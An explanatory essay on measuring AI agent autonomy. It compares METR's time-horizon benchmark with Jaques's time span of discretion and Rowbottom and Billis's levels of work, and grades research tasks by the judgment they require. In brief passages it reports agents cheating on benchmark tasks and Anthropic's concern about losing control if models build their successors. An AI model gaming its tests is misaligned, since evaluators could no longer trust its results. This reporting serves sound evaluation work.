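# Measuring AI agent autonomy by the discretion its tasks demand rather than their duration

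## What is the difference between a task's length and the discretion it demands?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as running code or searching the web to pursue a goal. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in time a human expert would need, at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Hours are easy to count and compare, but they don't measure how much of the work the worker has to decide. Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst and management consultant, called this discretion, and from the 1950s he tried to grade jobs by it.

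A long task can demand much less discretion than a short one. For example, a worker at an AI company might spend 600 hours labelling photographs from a rulebook that settles nearly every decision, with a supervisor checking the labels every day. A researcher at the same company might have an hour to decide whether to scale up a post-training recipe, which means committing a large amount of computing power to a way of refining a model when the method has looked good only in small trials. The researcher has no rule for judging how far to trust those trials or what else the company could do with the computers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt to list the tasks that make up AI research, gives this decision as an example of a task that needs "taste". *TastyBench*, a proposed test of research taste in language models, uses the word for the judgment that guides a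 researcher in open-ended decisions when there is no obvious way to find the answer.

Some labelling requires a lot of discretion. When companies train language models on human preferences, they ask annotators which of two answers is better. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found that annotators have extensive latitude wherever the guiding principles conflict or give no guidance. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration. Annotators who prioritise accuracy, referral to a doctor or calming the user will each prefer a different reply, and all three replies are defensible. The 600 hours of labelling here involve simpler questions, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle.

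The other qualification is that METR would not count those 600 hours as one long task. It defines a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. The labelling job therefore overstates the problem with measuring tasks by length. A fairer example would be a single task whose parts depend on one another, such as converting a large program into another programming language with a strict style guide and a complete set of tests. That could take months and still leave less to the worker's discretion than the researcher's hour.

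### Four kinds of time

"How long is the task?" has at least four answers. The figures below are invented, apart from the 600 hours and the one hour.

| Kind of time | Labelling photographs | Deciding whether to scale up |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour time: the working hours a skilled person would need | 600 hours | 1 hour |
| Running time: how long an AI agent works on it | A few hours, or minutes if many copies share the work | Minutes |
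| Calendar time until the result is due | 15 weeks | The same day |
| Interval before a supervisor reviews the work | 1 day | 2 months, when the large training run ends |

People most often confuse the time a task takes a person with the time it takes an agent. METR's time horizon measures human labour time, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far the AI company has handed its own research to its models, describes an engineer who pointed one of them, Claude, at a fault crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The agent did in about two hours what would have taken a person two to three days. Agents can also use more hours than people. On an open problem in AI safety, a group of parallel agents used 800 cumulative hours where two researchers had worked for about a week, though the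 agents also got much further.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares running time with METR's figure. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one stretch in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same period, was nearly five hours. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. METR measured how long tasks take a person, and the agent attempted them with no user present, while Anthropic timed software that pauses for questions and gets interrupted.

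In ordinary management, a task's due date can differ from the interval at which the work is reviewed. Global RO's *Determining the complexity of a role*, a training session for people who apply Jaques's method, has a good test for whether a manager who gives an employee a twelve-month plan has really set a twelve-month task. The plan is one twelve-month task if the employee may miss the projections for eleven months as long as the year's result arrives, but it is twelve one-month tasks if a bad month brings trouble at once. Conversations along the way don't shorten the task as long as the manager uses them only to catch gross errors.

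METR's time horizon does not account for the review interval. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) considers whether an agent with a three-year time horizon would match a person who works for three years with a manager's usual feedback or one who works that long with none. The question has no right answer, because none of the test tasks involves going back and forth with a human.

### What the instructions leave open

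Jaques divided the content of every job into prescribed and discretionary parts. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Crossman and Baker, 1969), a critical test of his method, restated his definitions. Prescribed content is what the worker has to do according to defined, objectively verifiable specifications. Discretionary content, or discretion, is the part of the work in which no identifiable outside control eliminates choice.

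In their example, a foreman sends a newly hired junior operator out to buy a special wrench. The foreman can specify the size, quality, price range and perhaps the make, as well as the deadline, route and means of transport. Each instruction removes a choice only if the foreman can check whether the operator followed it. If the foreman cannot describe the tool or name the shop unambiguously, more instructions will not help, and he has to send someone experienced or go himself.

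That condition about checking matters a good deal for AI agents. The instruction "Write clean code", for example, prescribes almost nothing. By contrast, in a test that Anthropic runs on each new model, the model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. The checks and the measured running time prescribe the goal and the standard of success, but the model has discretion over which changes to try and in what order. A single task can thus have a fixed goal and an open method, and the hours a skilled person spends on it won't show which parts are prescribed and which are left to discretion.

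Discretion is also different from difficulty or expertise. A long calculation by a known method can require rare expertise but hardly any discretion. Bioss' *The Day of Judgement*, an essay on Jaques's thought, describes exercising discretion as imagining, formulating and carrying out a course of action that nobody has prescribed. Jaques held that knowledge is a tool of work but is not enough by itself, because the problems have no absolutely correct answer.

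### Discretion demanded, granted and exercised

The discretion a task demands is what somebody must decide to get the work done. Discretion granted is what the supervisor permits the worker to decide, and discretion exercised is what the worker actually decides. The scaling-up decision demands the same discretion whoever makes it, but a company could let an AI agent's choice stand or accept only a recommendation that a researcher must approve. An agent with full permission might still ask a researcher to decide.

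Workers can also take on longer tasks than their jobs require. One of the Global RO trainers interviewed a manager who said a subordinate's longest task was 18 months. The subordinate, asked separately, described a three-year project. The manager knew about the project but had never made it part of the job.

A fourth thing to distinguish is the agent's capability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose how independently an agent operates, whatever its capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on simple, well-scoped work. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses the same distinction in a governance scheme with five levels of "allowed autonomy", from single tasks at a human's explicit request to delegated authority within an organisation's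 policies. These levels describe what an organisation permits, so a high level is not evidence that the agent decides well.

Usage records mostly show how much discretion users grant and how much agents exercise. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason (35% of stops) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic infers that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise, partly because the longest stretches of work lengthened smoothly between October 2025 and January 2026 instead of jumping with each new model. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because a usage log will look much the same whether an agent seldom makes decisions for lack of ability,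 permission or opportunity.

### Why the distinction matters for AI research

Many forecasters want to know when AI will fully automate AI research, because they expect this to speed up AI progress enormously and perhaps set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems in quick succession. Anthropic says the risk of humans losing control may also grow if models can build their own successors. Epoch AI complains that forecasters have had to extrapolate from proxies such as computing power and task length, which are easy to measure but may miss much of what researchers do. The most obvious thing they might miss is choosing goals. Anthropic describes three levels of task that its staff progress through: fixing an export button that someone has reported broken, finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and deciding what the team should build next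 quarter. In 2026, it reported that Claude could work out the method for an underspecified problem, but that people still supplied the goal and Claude's judgment about which goals to choose still had large gaps. Choosing goals may be the last part of research to be automated, because nobody can write a test for success beforehand. Even so, it may be automated soon. Anthropic suggests that research taste could be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes, and it argues that most progress comes from incremental work that needs few new ideas.

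### What a scale of discretion would have to do

Anyone who proposes to grade tasks by discretion needs evidence that the grades mean something, and judging that evidence requires a few terms from measurement theory. Reliability is consistency on repetition. A rater who gives the scaling-up decision a 4 out of 5 in March should give it a 4 in April if the task hasn't changed. Inter-rater agreement is consistency between people, as when two analysts separately interview the same manager about the same job and both arrive at 18 months. Such agreement can mislead because, as one of the Global RO trainers pointed out, the first interview makes the manager settle on a figure, which the manager may then simply repeat to the second analyst.

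Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Suppose someone graded discretion by counting the words in a task's instructions. Raters would always agree on the count, but it would still be a poor guide to discretion, because long instructions can mean that a task is tightly prescribed or just that it is complicated.

Another difference is that hours are equal units, while the steps on a rating scale may not be equal. The ninth hour of a task adds as much length as the second. Epoch AI rates how far AI has automated each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the task with little or no human involvement. A 4 is more than a 3, but nobody knows whether going from 3 to 4 is as big a change as going from 1 to 2, so an average rise of one point has no fixed meaning.

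METR's measure and Jaques's are both durations. METR counts hours of labour, while Jaques's time span of discretion is the longest period for which the holder of a job must use judgment before the result is due or a supervisor reviews it. A sceptic once told one of the Global RO trainers that an airline pilot's longest task is a flight of five hours at most. When the trainer telephoned him, Jaques said that he had last measured the job at 18 months, because an airline needs about that long to see from the record how a pilot balances punctuality against the passengers' comfort.

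Using the second clock does not resolve the scaling-up example, though. The trainers accept that a task can be short and very complex, and they say that time span belongs to a job, not to a single task. They also say that if a manager allows two months for a forecast of the next 18 and will judge it by its method, the task lasts two months. The researcher has to weigh the same things however the company judges the decision. But by the trainers' reasoning, the decision is a one-hour task if the company judges only how the researcher reached it, and a two-month task if the researcher must answer for how the training run turns out.

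Jaques's followers and critics disagree about what time span measures. Craddock and Koplowitz, in *FAQ about Requisite Organization*, a defence of his theory, call it a measure of the discretion a job requires, but say it is not a "type or amount of discretion", only the length of the longest task. Laner and colleagues read it as an index of the amount of discretion. Discretion cannot be measured directly, so Jaques used the time a supervisor stays away as a proxy, and they regarded the assumption that the two rise in proportion as a working hypothesis. The assumption is at least plausible for people, since few managers leave a worker alone for a year with nothing to decide, but software is easier to leave alone. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs bulk calculations in the background without supervision. Nobody may look at it for months, even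 though it has next to nothing to decide.

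## What does the length of tasks an AI can complete tell us?

METR measures an agent's time horizon by giving people and agents the same tasks, timing the people and counting how often the agents succeed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

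### How METR calculates a time horizon

Sixty-six of the tasks are single steps that take a person 30 seconds at most, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions. The remaining seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering. A program scores every answer.

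To find out how long each task takes, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do it as fast as they could. It took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. METR ignored failed attempts, which made up nearly half of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, because people often failed for reasons it considered irrelevant. For 21 tasks it had no human times, so its researchers estimated them.

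Each agent then attempted each task about eight times (METR later cut this to six). METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. Where the score is a matter of degree, such as how fast a program runs, it sets a pass mark at roughly human performance. Finally, it fits this curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's human labour time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and equals 50% when x is zero. METR already has t and the agent's results, and finds the values of h and β that fit them best.

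Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6, which is roughly the average on the original tasks according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* A one-hour task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so x is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the chance of success, σ(1.2), is 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so x is −1.2 and the chance of success is 23%. For an 80% chance, x has to be 1.39, which means a task 2.3 halvings shorter than the horizon, or about 48 minutes. This 80% horizon is about a fifth of the agent's 50% horizon, consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

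An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length therefore leaves a lot of the variation in success unexplained, even among these fairly uniform tasks.

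### The latest figures

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's newest estimates. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that takes these figures from The Information. The table draws on three other sources for the models in between. METR (2026) re-estimated older models in January, when it enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

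| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (released 2019) | March 2025 | 2 seconds | – |
| o3 | January 2026 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
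| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long for the suite to measure reliably |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | – |

The January figures are probably a little high. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and the tasks. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days for 2019 to early 2025. On the larger suite, METR estimated 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between those two estimates, so it isn't good evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down since January. If that rate holds, horizons will reach a working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had projected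 that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### Why the suite ran short of long tasks

METR can measure an agent's horizon only if the suite has plenty of tasks that the agent fails. By early 2026 the best agents succeeded at most of the tasks METR could give them, so a few results on the longest tasks determined where the curve crossed 50%. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The figure "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limits of the suite as much as the ability of the model.

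Long tasks are scarce mainly because they are expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt a task, so timing one 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of skilled work, and some of those people would fail. As the website emptysqua.re points out, people also failed if they hadn't finished after eight hours. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

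The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. It is unclear whether the method still works at that length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data up to May, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect that difficulty for AI will keep rising at the same rate as tasks get longer than the existing ones.

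### What the measure does well

Hours are a ratio scale because they have equal units and a true zero. People who have never seen the test can also understand them, because most people have some idea of what a colleague can do in a day. A score of 60% on a benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing the questions.

The scale has also stayed useful for an unusually long time. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. METR's scale has measured models from GPT-2, at two seconds, to GPT-6 Astra, at a working week, a difference of about 16 doublings. METR needs roughly a thousand runs to test one model, which is practical because the scoring is automatic.

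The trend in time horizons is more robust than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

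Measuring capability in units of time does not put capability itself on a ratio scale. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can say whether capability itself is growing exponentially. This seems right, but METR's chart still seems to track some real ability at these tasks, even where the hours are off. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without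 converting it into hours, and after rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's published horizons.

### What METR's own authors say it doesn't show

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that posts sharing METR's graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. One of the method's main authors wrote METR's January 2026 note on its limits partly to correct such readings. He stands by the long-run trend but says many people overstate how precise the figures are. The figures have usually been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for recent models.

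People also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon. METR points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The agent in the worked example would reach 98% only on tasks of under three minutes, an estimate that relies on a part of the curve for which METR has little data. Doubling the agent's horizon to eight hours would raise its success on one-hour tasks only from 77% to 86%. The remaining failures may also take people longer to sort out.

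Horizons differ widely between kinds of work. In July 2025 METR compared nine existing benchmarks and added data on Tesla's self-driving software. Science questions, maths contests and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen was 40 to 100 times shorter, but it was growing about as fast. The self-driving horizon was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

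In some domains, length didn't work as a measure at all. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos of under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. The price of freelance programming jobs, which ought to reflect the hours they take, also didn't predict one OpenAI model's success. METR considers the horizon meaningless and leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models, which means that doubling a task's length raises their odds of failure by less than 28%. A scale of discretion should pass a similar test, because a grade that doesn't predict which tasks agents fail would be little use for measuring their progress.

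Measured horizons also depend heavily on how much the timed people knew beforehand. METR's tasks are meant to need no background, so the times are those of a new hire or a freelance contractor. Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted. If the same ratio applied generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of work by an experienced insider. Contractors presumably spend many of the extra hours learning how the code works and what the team's conventions are, which makes the task longer without requiring more discretion.

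### Tasks with the goal already settled

METR wants its tasks to be self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check. These requirements are reasonable, because four people's times are comparable only if they all did the same task and stopped at the same point, and nobody can write a scoring program without first deciding what counts as success. But the requirements also mean that the tasks mostly have a fixed goal and an open method, like Anthropic's test of speeding up code. For example, whoever works on the trading tool doesn't have to decide whether making it faster is the most useful improvement.

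The researcher's decision about whether to scale up a post-training recipe could hardly be included in such a suite because it is very hard to score, even though it is easy to time. After two months, the large training run might show whether the recipe worked, but it wouldn't show what the company would have gained by using its computers for something else.

Routine maintenance of the suite strengthens the effect. In its January update, METR removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, agents could easily cheat or the scoring had errors. These are sensible fixes, but clarifying an instruction may leave the worker less to work out.

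Critics can also argue that the selection may distort the trend as well as the level. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and this is easiest when a program can recognise success. Models should therefore improve fastest at the sort of task METR can include. METR largely concedes the point about level in its January note. To avoid overstating real-world performance, gradable tasks would have to be more realistic than the ones AI companies build for training, which METR admits is hard.

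Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's performance on their own internal work. His figures imply that at 80% success the horizon is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates derived from benchmarks for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer. Those estimates are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than measured directly by METR, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone to complete. To explain the whole gap, however, these two problems would have to account for a factor of more than 30.

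METR's best reply is that a constant gap makes little difference to a forecast. Kwa and colleagues wrote that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still have agents doing many tasks of days or weeks within a decade. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of ten sets the forecast back by one year, and Naam's factors of 33 and 41 set it back by about a year and a half. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the gap is constant. Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, but that is only four months of data from one company. As evidence against widening, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks but improved at them at a similar rate, although a program could score all of those tasks too. METR has said that it doesn't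 know whether benchmarks and real work differ by a constant factor or in their rate of progress.

METR has since begun to treat the two kinds of work separately. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up on "verifiable tasks" but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The November update also includes tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. METR's researchers had to score the designs themselves because no program could have distinguished a useful evaluation from a useless one.

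## How do time span of discretion and levels of work grade a job?

Employers have long had to grade work that no program can score. A company must decide, for example, whether a research manager should earn more than a head of sales, without a common unit for what the two produce. Elliott Jaques thought time could be that unit. He graded each job by its time span of discretion, the longest period its holder must rely on judgment before a deadline or a review. Rowbottom and Billis, in *Organisational Design*, later graded jobs by what the holder has to work out rather than by time.

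### How the idea arose

Jaques developed the method at the Glacier Metal Company, a British maker of metal parts. According to the GO Society, which promotes his ideas, the firm became one of the first projects of the Tavistock Institute, a new research centre, in 1948, and Jaques worked on it for 17 years. Glacier set pay by job evaluation, in which an analyst gives each job points for factors such as skill, effort and responsibility, but it kept having disputes about how much more one job should pay than another. Laner and colleagues recount that job evaluation worked well enough in normal times but tended to fail in critical periods. Jaques decided to replace the scheme rather than revise it.

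Jaques later traced his idea to a question somebody asked him at Glacier about why people quoted a labourer's pay by the hour or the week and an executive's by the year. He began to suspect that this was more than a convention. He set out the method in *Measurement of Responsibility* (1956) and *Equitable Payment* (1961), and wrote the *Time-Span Handbook* (1964) as a purely practical guide to measuring jobs and setting their pay. In a later book, *Requisite Organization*, he used the same measure to design whole companies.

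### The rules for measuring a job

An analyst first breaks the job into tasks, each with an objective, a date on which the manager assigns it and a target completion date. The target is the date the manager sets, even if the worker misses it.

Many jobs involve several tasks at once, and the jobholder has to decide which to start, which to interrupt and how much effort to give each. Jaques regarded these decisions as the main use of discretion in such jobs. Someone who keeps putting off a year-long task to deal with urgent requests may appear to be doing well until the year is almost over. The time span of such a job is therefore the longest target completion time among its tasks.

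Other workers do one task at a time, in an order that the supervisor sets. They still have to balance speed against quality. A supervisor soon notices slow work, but may take much longer to notice slightly poor work. In these jobs, time span is the longest that marginally substandard judgment could go undetected. A machinist's job therefore has a longer time span if the supervisor inspects the work after every four batches than if the supervisor inspects it after each one.

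The word "marginally" matters in the rule. A Global RO trainer gives the example of an air traffic controller, whose job Jaques had measured at six months. If a controller sends two aircraft to the same place, everybody knows at once, but it takes about six months of records to tell whether a controller is consistently a little too slow or too fast.

Jaques's original method relied on this delay, which he called the review point. Review points proved hard to determine, so he later used target completion times instead. But Laner and colleagues found that targets were also hard to determine in many jobs done one task at a time, and often looked arbitrary. An analyst may therefore measure managers by their targets and machinists by the delay before errors show. For this reason, Laner and colleagues suspected that time span was two or three scales joined together. If they were right, a time span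 of two months might mean different things for a machinist and an engineer.

Some tasks have no explicit target because nobody assigns them individually. The service manager of a car dealership, for example, has a standing responsibility to arrange repairs whenever customers ask for them. Jaques, quoted in *TimeSpan*, a presentation on the method by Solaas, Kraines and Lindberg (2009), held that the general limits on cost, time and quality imply a maximum time for each such task, which the analyst can find by successive approximation. A Global RO trainer did this with a manager who wanted a subordinate to be "always improving quality". The trainer asked whether the subordinate should be working on quality ten years ahead, and the manager said that was impossible. The trainer then suggested a week, which was too short. They narrowed the range until they reached 18 months.

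### The interview

The analyst interviews the manager of the job, because the manager decides how long the holder may take. Laner and colleagues found that they first had to learn how the organisation worked and then teach each manager the method's definitions. The analyst often speaks as if he or she were the manager's new subordinate. A worksheet by Solaas and colleagues includes questions like these:

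- What are some of the longer-term assignments you give me?
- By when must I complete each of them, and would you give me any longer?
- Do I only keep you informed of progress, or must I hand back each phase before I begin the next?

Interviewers ask about phases to find out who is responsible for the whole project. If the manager takes back each finished phase before assigning the next, interviewers measure the longest phase rather than the whole project. They also have to keep asking about longer tasks, because managers tend to describe a typical task or the most important one.

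In a demonstration by Global RO, a manager described the job of an employee relations director, who was to move the company away from an outside firm that handled its payroll and other personnel work. Whenever the manager mentioned things the director should be thinking about or working on, the interviewer asked what the director had to accomplish. The manager allowed up to six months for a plan and 18 months for the move. When the interviewer asked about longer tasks, she considered two years but settled on 18 months. She said she didn't want to give a new subordinate "the full leash yet", although she knew he was capable of more.

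That remark points to a problem with the method. The interview measures how much discretion the manager is willing to grant, which may be less than the work demands. A more trusting manager could give the same director the same project and report a longer time span.

Followers of Jaques nevertheless call the measure objective. The Global RO trainers compare it to hanging a picture. Someone uses judgment to choose the height, but once the picture is on the wall, anyone can measure it. Likewise, the manager chooses a target subjectively, but the target is a fact that any competent interviewer should be able to discover.

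Analysts can check the answer with the jobholder. For *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries* (1985), Gould interviewed 37 library employees about their tasks and asked each to identify their real manager. He then interviewed the managers, most of them several times, until they committed to target dates. When a time span fell on the border between two levels, he placed the job by the kind of judgment it seemed to require. He also asked the employees what pay they would consider fair. Jaques had used this "felt-fair pay" as a check because he found that people whose jobs had the same time span named similar amounts, though other researchers have disputed this finding.

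The interview sometimes fails to produce a time span. Gould could not get one for four of the 17 professional librarians, and he says that measurement may be impossible where lines of authority are weak. Jaques blamed inaccurate results on vague managers. In the *Time-Span Handbook*, he compared them to a butcher who puts his thumb on the scale, which doesn't make the scale itself inaccurate. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the method harder to prove wrong, because an analyst can attribute any odd result to a vague manager.

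### A research engineer's time span

Suppose that on 1 March a manager gives a research engineer three tasks: a software repair due the next day, an experiment due in three weeks, and a project to evaluate a new model, due on 1 July. The engineer is responsible for all three at once and decides how to divide her time. Her longest target completion time is four months, so that is the job's time span.

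| What changes | The job's time span |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 months |
| The evaluation needs 400 hours of work instead of 60 | 4 months |
| The engineer finishes the evaluation a month early | 4 months |
| The manager adds a dozen one-day repairs | 4 months |
| The manager allows six months for the evaluation | 6 months |
| The manager splits the evaluation into phases of one, two and one months, and approves each before assigning the next | 2 months |

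The calculation doesn't include the hours of work, which METR would count. The extra repairs may make her job harder by taking time away from the evaluation, but they don't change the job's time span.

Using only the longest task also discards a lot of information. An engineer who spends nearly all her time on one-day repairs has the same time span as a colleague who does almost nothing but four-month evaluations, as long as her longest task also takes four months. Laner and colleagues considered this a weakness of the method because the result depends on a single extreme value.

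### The strata

Jaques believed that time spans revealed distinct levels of work, which he called strata, with boundaries at three months and at one, two, five, ten and 20 years. O'Reilly's *Role Complexity and Task Complexity* describes the strata as real in the geological sense, with observable boundaries. Solaas and colleagues compare time span to temperature, which rises smoothly even though ice turns to water at one point and water to steam at another. The table combines their descriptions of the levels with Gould's.

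| Stratum | Time span | Kind of judgment | Typical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 day to 3 months | Following rules, while choosing how to do each task | Shop or office floor |
| II | 3 months to 1 year | Diagnosing each situation and handling several problems at once | First-line manager or specialist |
| III | 1 to 2 years | Anticipating a series of situations and designing procedures for them | Department manager or senior specialist |
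| IV | 2 to 5 years | Finding gaps in what exists and coordinating plans that affect one another | General manager |
| V | 5 to 10 years | Redefining the problem and looking beyond existing ideas and theories | Head of a subsidiary |
| VI | 10 to 20 years | Dealing with whole social and theoretical systems, often worldwide | Head of a group of subsidiaries |
| VII | 20 to 50 years | The same, over a longer period | Head of a very large corporation |

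The difference between strata III and IV is the hardest to see. According to the Global RO trainers, someone in stratum III can follow a chain in which A leads to B and B leads to C, while someone in stratum IV has to keep several such chains in mind and manage how they depend on one another. In the demonstration, the interviewer asked the manager which of these the director's job required. One chain at a time was enough, which agreed with the 18-month time span and put the job in the middle of stratum III.

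The boundaries mattered to Jaques because he thought managers should work exactly one stratum above their subordinates. If a manager and a subordinate are in the same stratum, the subordinate tends to go over the manager's head. If they are more than one stratum apart, the manager becomes impatient and gets drawn into too much detail.

### Levels defined by the work itself

Rowbottom and Billis acknowledged a large debt to Jaques but found time measures hard to use when designing an organisation in detail. They also objected that his theory didn't make clear what people at each level were supposed to produce. Their own levels describe the expected work. They developed these levels in large social welfare organisations and then applied them to hospitals, factories, banks and other employers.

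At level 1, called prescribed output, the worker knows what the result should look like. A talk published by the GO Society gives a well-made brick wall and a well-swept room as examples. The method may still require a lot of skill and discretion, and Rowbottom and Billis put craftsmen and senior clerks at the top of this level.

At level 2, situational response, the worker has to find out what each case needs. Typing a copy of a letter is level 1 work, but deciding what the letter should say is level 2. Supplying pills on request is also level 1, but a doctor who diagnoses a patient and chooses a treatment works at level 2, because the patient may need something other than what they asked for.

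Level 3, systematic provision, involves designing a way to handle a continuing flow of such cases with a given staff and equipment. One example is a better system for dealing with complaints. People at level 2 may also write procedures, but only for level 1 work. A level 3 system has to guide people who use their own judgment, so it includes directions such as "give special attention to first-time customers" as well as firm rules.

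At level 4, comprehensive provision, the worker has to provide a complete range of products or services and look for needs that nobody has raised yet. This means planning new facilities and negotiating budgets as well as making the best of what already exists. At level 5, field coverage, even the range of products is left open. A level 4 manager might be responsible for kitchen chairs and a level 5 manager for furniture. Rowbottom and Billis tentatively added level 6, for work that covers several fields, such as that of a dean responsible for physics, metallurgy, chemistry and biology, and level 7, which is broader still.

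Most of METR's tasks would probably count as level 1, because their goals are already settled. Converting a large program into another language would also be level 1, even if it took a person several months. An agent's time horizon could therefore grow from minutes to months without showing that the agent can do level 2 work. However, level 1 covers everything from sweeping a room to skilled craftsmanship, so the scale is too coarse to show much of the progress METR has measured. Rowbottom and Billis accept that responsibility also varies within each level, but they don't offer a detailed scale for these differences.

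### Research jobs on both scales

Neither Jaques nor Rowbottom and Billis graded jobs in AI research. The placements below apply their definitions to invented jobs with invented targets.

| Research job | Longest target | Jaques's stratum | Rowbottom and Billis's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments that somebody else has specified | 3 weeks | I | 1 |
| Finding out why a model fails and deciding what to test | 4 months | II | 2 |
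| Designing a system for evaluating every new model | 18 months | III | 3 |
| Running an evaluation department and deciding which kinds of evaluation it lacks | 3 years | IV | 4 |
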